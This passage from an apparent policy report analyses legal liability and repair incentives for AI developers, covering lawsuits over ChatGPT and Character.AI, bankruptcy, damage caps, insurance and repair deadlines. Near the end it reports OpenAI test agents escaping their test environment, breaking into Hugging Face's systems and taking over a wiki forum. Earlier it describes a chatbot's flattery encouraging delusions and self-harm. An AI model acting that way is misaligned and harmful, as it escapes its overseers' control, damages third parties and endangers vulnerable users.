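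A California judge ordered this suit coordinated with others in early 2026. Reports put the number at 12 or 13, perhaps because the judge left one further case for the coordinating court to consider (*Order Re*, 2026). The families' lawyers allege that GPT-4o's design put engagement ahead of safety. Some of the dead never used ChatGPT. The estate of a man who killed his mother and then himself says ChatGPT drove him to it, and the mother's estate is suing separately in state court. A federal judge ruled in April 2026 that the son's case could proceed alongside hers, according to Law360's *Emily Lyons v. OpenAi Foundation et al* (2025).

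More suits followed in October. Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that represents many of the plaintiffs, announced a case for the family of Mathias Habib, who died by suicide at 15. The family says he had no history of mental illness and that three months of philosophical conversations with ChatGPT convinced him he could not live a good life. Two adults in the same announcement say ChatGPT brought on psychosis, from which they are recovering. The legal grounds include product liability, negligence and wrongful death. Other suits concern different faults. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes one in which a woman's parents say the chatbot planned how she should reduce her seizure medicine, advice that a less flattering model might also have given.

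The attorneys general of eight states, including Arizona and West Virginia, sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, and Florida had sued in June. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, describe the main charge as false claims of safety, made especially to parents. The states say that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. They say its flattery and imitation of human feeling serve to hold users' attention and make them dependent. They also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent. California sued separately over a cyberattack by OpenAI's agents (California Attorney General, *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*).

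OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on industry-wide rules. A spokeswoman called the families' cases "incredibly heartbreaking" and said the company was still training ChatGPT to recognize distress. Altman has written that serious problems can arise "for a very small percentage of users in mentally fragile states". Clinicians told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that Altman may be understating the risk, because studies suggest 5% to 15% of people are prone to delusional thinking. In the Florida State University case, OpenAI denies that it could have known what the gunman planned.

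A state that sues over false statements about safety doesn't need victims to come forward, so the claim rate matters less. If courts also counted penalties per violation, as a New Mexico court did in that state's case against Meta, the nine states' suits could cost OpenAI far more than the families' suits.

### Did OpenAI weigh payouts against repair?

No published document shows OpenAI comparing the cost of compensating users with the cost of repairing GPT-4o. Jay Edelson, a lawyer for some of the families, says the company "had knowledge that their chatbot was killing people", but he is an opponent of the company, and the evidence supports a narrower claim. By its own account, OpenAI released the April update because users liked it, despite some testers' doubts. Its staff say it kept the March version because of its abilities, and OpenAI says it restored GPT-4o after paying customers asked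 for it. It also made repairs that it expected some users to dislike, and a company that cared only about daily use would not have released GPT-5 in the form it did.

The evidence on negligence is stronger. OpenAI's staff had worried about emotional dependence since 2020, when people fell in love with Replika, a companion app built on the company's technology. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research there, said that some harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". OpenAI had already listed sycophancy as a behaviour for ChatGPT to avoid, but had no sycophancy test that could stop a launch. Anthropic had built a sycophancy test in 2022. Under the Hand formula, it is hard to justify omitting a precaution with so small a burden. After the April episode, OpenAI promised to make sycophancy tests part of its launch process and to let behaviour problems block a release.

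The illustrative figures also suggest that OpenAI could not have decided whether to repair the fault by estimating payouts. Suppose each year without a repair led to 50 successful suits, and a repair would have prevented them all but cost $120 million a year in lost use. Paying victims would be cheaper only if the average award stayed below $2.4 million. A single verdict like the $243 million one against Tesla would cost about twice as much as a year of lost use. With so few suits and such varied awards, OpenAI could not have forecast its payouts with any confidence in 2025, though it could count returning users every day.

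The California cases could reveal the missing records. The most useful would be those showing how often users returned to less flattering versions of GPT-4o, and any forecasts that OpenAI's lawyers or finance staff made of claims against the company, though OpenAI could try to keep its lawyers' forecasts secret.

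## Limits on what an AI company can be made to pay

A company's wealth limits what a court can make it pay. OpenAI can probably afford any award that the families suing it are likely to win. Character.AI, a smaller company that faced similar suits earlier, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, and anyone it still owes money will have to share what is left after an auction of its assets. Legislators, judges and the company's own contracts set other limits. Each limit lowers the expected payout, and if one is low enough, leaving a known defect alone costs less than repairing it, even if every victim files a claim.

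### Character.AI from lawsuit to auction

Character.AI's users talk to chatbots with invented personalities, most of them created by other users. Two former Google engineers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, founded the company in 2021. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* that investors valued it at more than $1 billion in March 2023, when it had no revenue. In February 2024 Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide after months of conversations with a chatbot based on a *Game of Thrones* character. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued that October. Two Texas families also sued, alleging that a chatbot told a teenager to harm himself and suggested that killing his parents could be a "reasonable response" to limits on his screen time, according to Fortune (2025).

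Character.AI announced its main repair a year after Garcia sued. In October 2025 it said it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended chats with its characters, and it introduced an age-checking system. The company said this went further than its competitors had. The Kentucky Attorney General (2026), who sued in January, alleges that the ban applies only to users who report being under 18.

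Also in January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed in principle to settle suits by families in several states. *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026) reported that they disclosed no terms and admitted no liability. Google was a defendant because Character.AI's founders had worked on its chatbot technology, and it had rehired them in 2024 and licensed Character.AI's technology in a $2.7 billion deal. The settlements covered only the families who had sued. OpenClassActions' *Character.AI & Google Settle Teen Chatbot Harm Lawsuits* notes that there is no class action and no fund for anyone else. The Colorado agreements were still waiting for a judge's approval at the end of July, according to MLex's *Character Tech, Google settle Colorado suits over AI chatbots, parties tell court* (2026). The law firm Gibbs Mura filed a new suit on 13 August (*Character.AI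 Lawsuits for Child and Teen Harm*).

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October, with debts of more than $50 million according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. It told the court that high costs, together with possible liabilities from lawsuits and dealings with regulators, had left it short of cash. The costs look like the larger problem, and the company would have been in trouble even without the lawsuits. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), relying on 404 Media's account of the chief executive's statement to the court, reports that the company spent $56.1 million on computing and $19.7 million on staff between January and August. Revenue had never exceeded $5.3 million a month, and by August the company was losing $8 million to $9 million a month.

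### What a bankruptcy sale leaves for the families

A bankruptcy filing automatically halts most lawsuits against the company. States can usually still seek court orders about its conduct, but they have to wait with the other creditors for any money. Character.AI's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) says the company wants to sell its assets "free and clear of all liens, claims, interests, and encumbrances". If the court agrees, the buyer gets the chatbots without responsibility for past harm, and people with claims can be paid only from the sale proceeds.

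That money is modest. Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC won the platform, brand and AI models with a bid of more than $32 million in cash and other consideration, according to Character.AI's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The cash part was $24.7 million, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney bid another $20 million for a non-exclusive licence to some of Character.AI's intellectual property and some of its legal claims. A judge is due to consider both sales on 7 and 8 December, and Character.AI expects to complete them around 31 December. If it kept losing money at the August rate until then, it would use up $21 million to $24 million, about half of the cash from the two bids.

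Lenders with security over the company's assets are paid first from those assets, and the lawyers and bankers running the case are also paid before ordinary creditors. Injured people usually rank with the ordinary creditors, such as unpaid suppliers, and share what remains in proportion to their claims. If $10 million remained and this group was owed $100 million, a family with a $5 million claim would get $500,000. The real figures could be better or worse, because the court papers Bot Mutiny reviewed don't explain how the company will treat the lawsuits. In another recent bankruptcy, involving the job sites CareerBuilder and Monster, lenders recovered about $33.6 million of the nearly $363 million they were owed, according to Bloomberg Law's *CareerBuilder, Job Website Toppled by AI, Wraps Liquidation* (2025).

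Some families may recover more than this. Those who have already received their settlement money will probably keep it, and those who haven't may be able to collect from Google, whose obligations the bankruptcy does not cancel. Character.AI may also have liability insurance that pays injured people directly. But the terms of the settlements are secret, so outsiders can't tell how much of the payments depends on Character.AI's own money.

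People who have not yet sued are in the weakest position. *Character.ai says its 163 million users are not bankruptcy creditors* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company told the court it owed these past and present users no formal notice and that even emailing them would cost too much. It planned instead to announce the case on its blog and through its platform. A user injured by the product may well be a creditor but must file a claim before the court's deadline, which a parent who has never read the blog could miss. The appeals court that refused to protect GM from claims by owners it had not warned might have sympathized with such a parent, but its ruling does not bind a court in Delaware.

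### The judgment-proof problem

The law professor and economist Steven Shavell analysed the effect of limited wealth on safety in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). An injurer that cannot pay for all the harm it might cause ignores any loss beyond its own wealth, which falls on other people. It therefore takes too little care and engages in dangerous activities too often.

Suppose a known defect has a one in ten chance of causing a disaster that would cost victims $500 million, and repair would cost $10 million. The expected harm is $50 million, so the repair is worthwhile for society. But a company worth $60 million can lose only that much, so leaving the defect alone costs it an expected $6 million, which is less than the repair. The repair would be cheaper only for a company worth more than $100 million. The smaller company saves money by not repairing the defect even if every victim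 claims and wins. Punitive damages wouldn't change this, because the company would have no money left to pay them.

Shavell found that the problem is less severe under negligence than under strict liability. Suppose the $10 million repair only cuts the chance of disaster from one in ten to one in twenty. Under strict liability, a company that made the repair must still pay if the disaster happens. The repair therefore only halves its expected loss, and the company must be worth roughly $200 million before repairing is cheaper. Under negligence, a company that made a reasonable repair owes nothing, so repairing is cheaper once the company is worth just over $100 million.

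A company stands to lose the value of its whole business, including future profits, not just its cash. In 2023, Character.AI was worth more than $1 billion. Press reports of the 2024 Google deal said that much of the $2.7 billion went to buy out shareholders, so most of that value had left the company before Garcia sued. The two winning bids total a little over $52 million, or about 32 cents for each person who has used the service, so a company can own very little even when its chatbot has reached millions of people.

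Shavell's theory would predict no repair from a company in this financial condition, yet Character.AI restricted children's access while it was losing money every month. By then it faced an investigation by the Federal Trade Commission and pressure from state officials, who can restrict a product as well as fine its maker. Such orders work on a poor company because it can't pay to avoid them. More than 40 state attorneys general also asked the bankruptcy court to protect users' data, as Giella reports in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*. The winning bidder will not receive the accounts of users under 18.

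Smirks and Pangs is buying the platform for about $32 million. If it owns little else, a future victim would have no more to collect from it than past victims have to collect from the old company.

### State caps on damages

Many American states limit compensation for pain, grief and other losses that have no market price. Colorado, where some of the Character.AI families sued, raised its limits in 2025 to $1.5 million in most injury cases and $2.125 million for a death. Ohio's general limit is the greater of $250,000 and three times the financial loss, up to $350,000 for each victim.

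These limits reduce awards for children the most, because a child has no salary to replace and nearly all of the family's loss is grief. If the financial loss from a child's death is $300,000, a developer in Colorado would owe at most about $2.4 million in compensation. Using the Department of Transportation's 2013 value of a life, a repair that would prevent one such death is worth up to $9.1 million to society, but only $2.4 million to a developer that pays every claim.

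Limits that exempt the worst physical injuries can also apply to psychological injuries, the main kind in the chatbot suits. Ohio's limit exempts victims who lose a limb or can no longer care for themselves because of a physical injury. In 2022 the state's Supreme Court refused to apply the limit to a woman with severe psychological injuries from childhood sexual abuse. Someone who developed psychosis after using a chatbot would have to persuade a court to extend that exception.

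Supporters of these limits point out that juries vary widely in how much they award for suffering, which makes it hard for insurers to set premiums. That is a reason to guide juries, perhaps with a schedule of typical awards. A fixed maximum makes awards more predictable mostly by cutting the largest ones, which go to the people who lost the most.

State limits on punitive damages restrict the multiplier that would make up for victims who never claim. Florida's limit of three times compensation is at issue in the Tesla appeal, and Nebraska allows no punitive damages. Texas generally allows the greater of $200,000 or the sum of twice the financial loss and up to $750,000 of the award for other losses. In the worked example from the start of this report, 10,000 people each lose $50,000 and 5% of them claim. If those losses are all financial, each claimant in Texas could receive up to $200,000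 in punitive damages. The developer would then pay $125 million, more than enough to induce the $60 million repair. If each victim lost $500,000 instead, the Texas limit would be $1 million per claimant, and the developer would pay 15% of the total harm, down from 25% in the first case.

### The Supreme Court's limits on punitive damages

The US Constitution also limits punitive damages. In *BMW of North America v. Gore* (1996), the Supreme Court struck down a $2 million punitive award to a man who had lost $4,000 because BMW sold him a repainted car as new. It told courts to consider how blameworthy the conduct was, the ratio of punitive damages to the harm, and the civil penalties for similar misconduct. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the court suggested a single-digit ratio and added that when compensation is already substantial, the limit on punitive damages may be an equal amount.

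In the worked example, punitive damages of nine times compensation were enough to induce the repair, but punitive damages equal to compensation are not. Each of the 500 claimants would receive $50,000 in compensation and $50,000 in punitive damages, so the developer would pay $50 million, $10 million less than the repair would cost.

*Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) is a more basic obstacle to Polinsky and Shavell's multiplier. An Oregon jury had awarded a smoker's widow $79.5 million in punitive damages, and the company argued that part of the award punished it for harming other smokers. The Supreme Court held that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant for injuring people outside the case. The multiplier does nearly that, because it adds a sum to each claimant's award for people who never claimed. A jury may still consider harm to others when it decides how blameworthy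 the conduct was, which leaves some room for larger awards against a company that knowingly endangered thousands of people.

Because the court refers to civil penalties, if a state sets a low maximum fine for an AI developer, the developer can also cite that fine as evidence that a large punitive award is excessive.

### What the terms of service say

AI companies also limit their liability in their contracts with users. OpenAI's consumer terms of December 2024 limited its total liability to what the user had paid for the service in the previous 12 months or $100, whichever was greater. For a subscriber paying $20 a month, that is $240. Anthropic's consumer terms contained a similar limit based on six months of payments. If courts enforced a $240 limit for all 10,000 victims in the worked example, compensating them would cost $2.4 million, and the developer would not choose a $60 million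 repair.

Contract terms that limit a company's liability are not always enforceable. OpenAI's terms limit its liability only as far as the law allows, and California law does not let a company contract out of responsibility for fraud or deliberate injury. In 2025 the state's Supreme Court confirmed that this rule also bars clauses that limit the damages for deliberate injury. Courts are often reluctant to enforce liability limits when a consumer has suffered physical harm. Children can usually cancel contracts they have signed, which matters for a service that was popular with teenagers.

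People who never agreed to a company's terms can sue as if the terms did not exist. They include a pedestrian hit by a car, a person defrauded with a chatbot's help, and the estate of the woman whose son killed her after using ChatGPT. Parents may also have their own claim over a child's death, separate from any contract the child accepted. The liability limit in the terms therefore works best against adult users with financial losses, who may have no other reason to see a lawyer.

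Even an unenforceable clause can lower the claim rate, because people may believe it. Terms can also require private arbitration, where victims can't join together and other victims may never hear of the result. In September 2025 a mother told a US Senate committee that Character.AI had tried to force her family into arbitration under terms that limited its liability to $100. The company denied offering $100 or claiming such a limit in her case.

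### Maximum penalties in California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect in 2027. It caps penalties at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version the legislature first passed allowed up to $10 million and $30 million.

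Both laws apply their main duties to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A developer at that threshold earns $1 million in about 18 hours. Character.AI, whose best month brought in $5.3 million, would have fallen below it. The penalties apply to failures to publish, to report, or to follow a company's own safety plan, so a developer that leaves a known defect in place may not have broken either law.

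The number of violations could matter more than the maximum penalty for each. The $25 billion order against Meta in October 2026, in New Mexico's privacy case, was based on the 43.9 million violations jurors counted. But failing to publish a safety plan would most naturally count as one violation, however many people use the model. Taiwan's penalty for scam ads grew with each ad, and a penalty for AI defects would have to grow with the number of people exposed to approach the size of the harm.

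The table applies the American limits to the worked example with a 5% claim rate and a repair cost of $60 million.

| Limit | Developer pays | Cheaper for the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Terms of service limit of $240 a person | $0.12 million | Pay |
| Full compensation, no punitive damages | $25 million | Pay |
| Full compensation and a $1 million civil penalty | $26 million | Pay |
| Punitive damages equal to compensation | $50 million | Pay |
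| Texas limit on punitive damages | $125 million | Repair |
| Punitive damages of nine times compensation | $250 million | Repair |

The last three rows assume that every claimant proves misconduct serious enough for punitive damages, which few would manage. If only one in ten did, the developer would pay $35 million under the Texas limit and $47.5 million with punitive damages at nine times compensation, and would not repair the defect in either case.

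### Bills that would shield developers

Some legislators want to limit liability further. In June 2025 Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act in the US Senate. It concerns AI that doctors, lawyers, engineers and other professionals use to serve clients. A developer would be immune from most civil suits over the system's errors if it published a description of the model and the instructions that govern its behaviour, and told professionals about the model's known limits and failures. The developer would have 30 days to update this documentation after discovering a new kind of failure. The immunity would not cover reckless or wilful misconduct.

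The bill would require the developer to describe a known defect, but not to repair it. As long as leaving the defect in place did not count as reckless, the developer would expect to pay those clients nothing, and the professional would face any malpractice claim.

The best argument for this arrangement is that a professional can sometimes prevent the harm more cheaply than the developer. Suppose hospitals use a diagnostic model on two million scans a year, and it misses a rare tumour. A repair would cost $60 million and last only until the developer replaces the model next year. If a radiologist can check for the tumour at $5 a scan, the checks cost $10 million a year, and a warning is better than the repair. If each check costs $50, the total is $100 million, and the repair is better. Under the RISE Act, liability would give the developer no reason to make that repair, although hospitals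 might switch to a rival or demand a lower price. Professionals can't retrain a model, and they may not know how often it fails in cases like theirs.

As introduced in 2026, Illinois Senate bill SB 3444 would protect developers of the most expensive models from liability for "critical harms", such as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in property damage. The protection would apply only if the developer had published safety and transparency reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. OpenAI supported the bill, saying it would reduce serious risks while letting people and businesses use the technology. Anthropic opposed it, arguing that transparency should not give developers immunity.

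The liability shield in SB 3444 would start at 100 deaths, which come to $910 million at $9.1 million a life. The largest AI companies could pay that. Supporters can argue that a shield gives up little because no company could pay for a true catastrophe, but this threshold is much lower. The shield would therefore remove liability where the threat of paying could still influence these companies. It would also create an odd incentive, because a developer could owe more for 90 deaths than for 100.

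Supporters of both kinds of bill also say that fear of lawsuits slows the development of useful products and that insurers will not cover an unlimited risk. Such delays do harm when a product prevents more harm than it causes, and Viscusi's findings on jurors suggest that courts can punish companies for weighing risks sensibly. But immunity protects good and bad products alike, and victims bear the losses. A rule that protected a developer only when its decision not to repair was reasonable, as Viscusi's safe harbour is meant to do, would still give developers a reason to fix defects that are cheap to repair.

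Congress could also limit liability by overriding state law, the basis for most injury claims. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered federal lawyers to challenge state AI laws and officials to propose a national standard. An executive order cannot itself abolish the right to sue under state law. In March 2026 the White House published a legislative framework that recommended, among other things, that states not penalize developers for other people's unlawful use of their models. The wording of any statute would determine whether it overrode ordinary negligence and product liability claims or only rules written specifically for AI.

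By contrast, the AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley proposed in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products under federal law, let victims sue developers over defective designs, and restrict the use of contract terms to escape liability. Bills that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027, when its current term ends, will lapse.

### The European Union removes a ceiling

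European law is about to move in the opposite direction from the immunity bills. The EU's new Product Liability Directive will no longer let member states cap a producer's total liability for deaths and injuries from identical products with the same defect. The 1985 directive allowed caps of at least 70 million ecus, the forerunner of the euro, and Germany set its cap at €85 million.

Suppose a fault causes 10,000 people in Germany €50,000 of harm each, and repairing it would cost €100 million. Under the old ceiling, a developer facing only strict liability would pay at most €85 million even if every victim claimed, so compensation would always cost less than the repair. Without the ceiling, the repair is cheaper once more than 20% of victims claim. The ceiling never applied to victims who could prove negligence, but negligence by a software company is hard to prove.

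The directive covers software whether people install it or use it over the internet, except free and open-source software supplied outside a business. It does not require anyone to issue updates, but liability for a missing safety update generally lasts for ten years after the product went on sale, and for up to 25 years if an injury was slow to appear. A developer that stops supporting an old model while people still use it can therefore continue to owe compensation. This gives developers more reason to repair a model they are about to replace, but only if people keep using it.

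If the developer is outside Europe, victims can usually sue the importer or the company's representative in the EU, but they may still find that nobody can pay. The directive allows member states to use compensation schemes for victims of insolvent companies but does not require them to set any up. The European Commission proposed a separate law to make fault-based claims over AI easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

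### Compulsory insurance

Removing legal limits on liability makes no difference if the company cannot pay more anyway. Most countries require drivers to carry insurance for this reason, and some scholars propose the same for AI developers. In the earlier example, with a one in ten chance of a $500 million disaster, a law could require the company to carry $200 million of cover. An insurer that knew about the defect would charge at least $20 million for the policy, and far less after a repair. The $10 million repair would then save the company more than it cost, even if the company were worth only $60 million, and any requirement above $100 million would have the same effect.

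Compulsory insurance works only if the insurer can tell whether the company has made the repair. Shavell showed in 1986, and in more detail in a 2005 article on minimum assets and compulsory insurance, that the requirement can otherwise make matters worse. If the premium is the same with or without the repair, the company saves nothing by repairing, and the policy protects the $60 million it would otherwise have lost. An insurer of AI systems would need access to test results, incident logs and perhaps the model itself, as well as information about faults the company would prefer not to disclose.

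Known defects are hard to insure because policies commonly exclude harm that the customer expected or already knew about. An insurer that discovered a memo like Ivey's might refuse to pay, leaving victims no better off than if the company had no insurance. Laws on compulsory car insurance often prevent this by making the insurer pay the victim first and recover the money from the driver afterwards. A similar rule for AI would protect victims while leaving the developer responsible for what it concealed. In California, insurers may not cover punitive damages, so a company too poor to pay them would still escape any multiplier.

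The market for such cover is small. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had arranged insurance of up to $300 million for new AI risks, though one person familiar with the policy put the figure much lower. The following month the newspaper reported that several large American insurers had asked regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from ordinary business policies. Insurers have little data on how often AI systems cause harm. They also worry that one fault in a widely used model could produce thousands of claims at once, whereas claims from car accidents are mostly independent of one another.

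Compulsory insurance could also shut out small developers who can't afford it, including some whose products are safe. A requirement that grew with the number of users, or with how dangerous the use is, would reduce this problem. It would have applied to Character.AI, with its tens of millions of young and adult users, long before the company was worth $52 million, but not to a start-up with a few hundred customers.

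Nuclear power is an example of how to cover losses too large for any insurer. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, each American reactor operator must buy the largest private policy available, now $500 million a site. If an accident causes more damage than that, all operators contribute to a shared fund of roughly $16 billion. In exchange, the law limits the industry's liability to the total of the two. Victims are sure of far more money than one bankrupt operator could provide, but operators have little financial reason to prevent damage above the limit.

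In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), law professor Gabriel Weil argues that when an AI system causes a limited harm that could have been a catastrophe, the court should add punitive damages for the uninsurable risk the developer took. The developer would then pay before any disaster occurred, while it still had money. A judge would have difficulty approving such an award under the Supreme Court's current limits on punitive damages, because it would be very large compared with the harm in the case. Legislators would probably have to change the law first, perhaps by making the sum a civil penalty.

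## Deadlines for repair in law and in proposals for AI

Liability and insurance put a price on leaving a known defect in place. A *repair deadline* gives a developer a fixed time to correct the defect, usually with a penalty for missing it. Such deadlines are rare. Most of the time limits cited in calls for faster repairs apply to reporting a fault or taking down one harmful item, so a company can meet them while the fault continues to harm people.

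### Reporting, removing and repairing

Suppose a chatbot gives some users dangerous advice about medicine doses. A duty to *report* requires the developer to tell a regulator, or the users, within a set time. A duty to *remove* requires a website to delete a particular item, such as a posted copy of the advice, once somebody complains. Only a duty to *repair* requires the developer to change, restrict or withdraw the chatbot so that it doesn't give other users the same advice.

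| Rule | Duty | What starts the clock | Time allowed | Highest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US vehicle safety rules | Report | A decision that the defect affects safety | 5 working days | $27,874 a car, $139.4 million in all |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Report | The maker learns of attacks using a flaw | 24 hours for a first warning | €15 million or 2.5% of turnover |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Report | The provider learns of a serious incident | 2 to 15 days | Set by each country |
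| US Take It Down Act | Remove | A valid request | 48 hours | $53,088 a violation (2025) |
| US cybersecurity directive | Repair | The agency lists a flaw as under attack | 3 days for the worst flaws | None |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Repair | An order from a regulator | At most 15 working days | Ban or withdrawal |

The event that starts a deadline running can matter more than the deadline's length. GM's engineers classed a stalling car as an inconvenience, so the five-day deadline for reporting a safety defect did not start. A deadline that starts when the company learns of an incident is harder to avoid in this way, but it gives the company a reason not to look for incidents. A deadline that starts when an outsider acts avoids both problems if the outsider can find the fault.

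### Deadlines for reporting

NHTSA's *Defect and Noncompliance Responsibility and Reports* sets the five-day limit for vehicles. The truck maker International Harvester wanted 15 days (Carter, 1971, *FMVSR Interpretation*), but the limit is still five. The fines have risen with inflation, and eCFR's *Civil penalties for violations of specified provisions of Title 49* gives the current figures. Today's maximum fine would come to about $64 a car for the 2.19 million cars in GM's ignition recall.

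American vehicle law also has something close to a repair deadline. If a dealer has not properly repaired a recalled car within 60 days of the owner bringing it in, the law presumes that the repair has taken too long, and the manufacturer must replace the car or refund the owner. This rule helps only owners who know about the defect, so it did not help GM's customers before 2014.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers software and connected devices. Its reporting duties began on 11 September 2026. A maker that learns of attackers using a flaw in its product must warn the authorities within 24 hours, send a fuller notice within 72 hours, and file a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. It must also tell affected users, which helps them protect themselves and claim compensation for any losses. The Act deals with security, so a chatbot that encouraged delusions would not trigger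 these duties.

Under the EU's AI Act, the provider of a *high-risk* system, such as one that screens job applicants, must report a serious incident within 15 days of learning about it. The limit is ten days if someone died and two days if critical infrastructure was seriously disrupted. In July 2026 the EU postponed the main high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for systems used in areas such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already need safety approval. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents without undue delay, and the postponement did not change that duty.

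California's SB 53 gives the largest developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. New York's RAISE Act will allow 72 hours. Neither law sets a deadline for repairing the fault that caused the incident.

A deadline that runs from when the developer learns of a problem can start late. *Fixed or just hidden?* (Hochberg 2026) describes a July 2026 incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI recognized the agents as its own only after Hugging Face publicly announced the break-in, so a 24-hour limit that ran from OpenAI's knowledge would not have started until then. A reporting deadline would have had more effect in another episode Hochberg describes, in which OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki forum and the company's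 leaders reportedly knew for weeks before the press revealed it.

### The 48-hour rule for intimate images

The Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* notes that platforms must also remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request. Platforms have had to run a system for these requests since May 2026, and the Federal Trade Commission can treat failure to remove an image as an unfair or deceptive practice.

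The 48-hour deadline suits its purpose, because an intimate image does more damage the longer it stays up. Critics expect some platforms to delete lawful images too, since the Act protects platforms that remove images by mistake in good faith and the deadline leaves little time to check. But the deadline doesn't apply to the software that made the image. In January 2026, users got Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, to produce large numbers of sexualized pictures of real people. Deleting each picture within two days would have left Grok able to make more. Repairing the defect meant restricting what Grok would draw, which xAI did under pressure from regulators in several countries.

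### Deadlines for repair

The clearest repair deadlines in American law apply to federal agencies. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a public list of software flaws that attackers are already using, and since 2021 it has set dates by which civilian federal agencies must deal with them. In June 2026 it replaced its older rules with Directive 26-04. CISA (2026) warned that attackers' use of AI may shorten the time between a patch's release and the first attacks on unpatched systems.

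According to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*, the new deadline depends on whether outsiders can reach the system, whether the flaw is on CISA's list, whether attackers can automate the whole attack, and whether they would gain total or only partial control. In the worst combination, an agency has three days to fix the flaw and must also check whether somebody has already broken in. Agencies have up to 60 days to fix other flaws, and the least urgent can wait for the next major upgrade.

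The law firm Wiley Rein's *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026) describes the three-day limit as applying to flaws that meet all four conditions. *美國CISA改漏洞管理規則，最高風險漏洞3天內須修補* (陳, 2026), on the Taiwanese site iThome, gives a broader reading of CISA's chart, in which a listed flaw in an exposed system also qualifies if attackers can either automate the attack or take total control. The earlier deadlines for listed flaws were mostly 14 to 21 days.

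Agencies have until 7 December 2026 to adopt the schedule, but CISA was already setting very short deadlines in October. Federal News Network's *CISA gives agencies days to patch critical PHP bugs* (2026) reported on Tuesday 27 October that agencies had until Thursday to patch flaws in PHP, a programming language used by many websites. According to DiMolfetta's *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws* (2026), the extent of successful attacks was still unclear.

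An agency can comply by fixing the flaw, disabling the software or taking it off the internet (Satter, 2026, *US shortens cyber fix window to three days as AI threats rise*). The deadline therefore applies to the organisation that uses the software, and CISA sets no deadline for the company that wrote it. But companies that sell cloud services to the government face similar rules, which FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves those services, has made compulsory from 7 December. An AI company that wants federal customers for its cloud service would have to follow these rules, but only for security flaws.

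From December 2027, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require makers to correct security flaws "without delay", generally for at least five years after sale, though it sets no number of days. Under the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system that has reason to think the system breaks the rules must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. "Immediately" is open to argument, but a regulator that finds a violation can set a deadline of at most 15 working days. If the provider misses it, the regulator can take the system off that country's market. This is the closest European law comes to a fixed repair deadline for AI, but because the high-risk rules have been postponed, regulators will hardly be able to use it against high-risk systems before December 2027.

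### The size of a daily penalty

In the worked example, the developer expects to pay $25 million in compensation over a year and could repair the defect for $60 million. A penalty of $100,000 for each day without a repair adds $36.5 million over the year. The total of $61.5 million is slightly more than the repair cost, so the developer repairs the defect, but small changes in the rule would reverse this result.

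| Rule | Penalties | Compensation | Total | Cheaper for the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 a day from the first day | $36.5 million | $25 million | $61.5 million | Repair |
| The same, after 30 days to repair | $33.5 million | $25 million | $58.5 million | Pay |
| $100,000 a day, with six months of use left | $18.3 million | $12.5 million | $30.8 million | Pay |
| $40,000 a day, after 60 days to repair | $12.2 million | $25 million | $37.2 million | Pay |
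| $1.3 million a day from the first day | $475 million | $25 million | $500 million | Repair |

The 30-day grace period in the second row is ordinary, but it is enough to make paying cheaper than repair again. To reverse that, the penalty would have to exceed about $104,000 a day. The third row shows that a daily penalty, like compensation, gives a developer little reason to repair a model it is about to replace.

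A legislator who doesn't know the repair cost could base the penalty on the harm. Victims who never claim lose $475 million in the year, or about $1.3 million a day. If the penalty equals that amount, the developer bears the whole $500 million of harm, so it would make any repair that cost less than that. With a penalty of $100,000 a day, the developer would refuse any repair that cost more than $61.5 million, including many that are worthwhile.

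These calculations assume that the regulator always learns of the defect. If it has only a 50% chance of finding out, the penalty must be about $192,000 a day to induce the $60 million repair. This again applies Polinsky and Shavell's multiplier, and it is a reason to combine repair deadlines with reporting duties.

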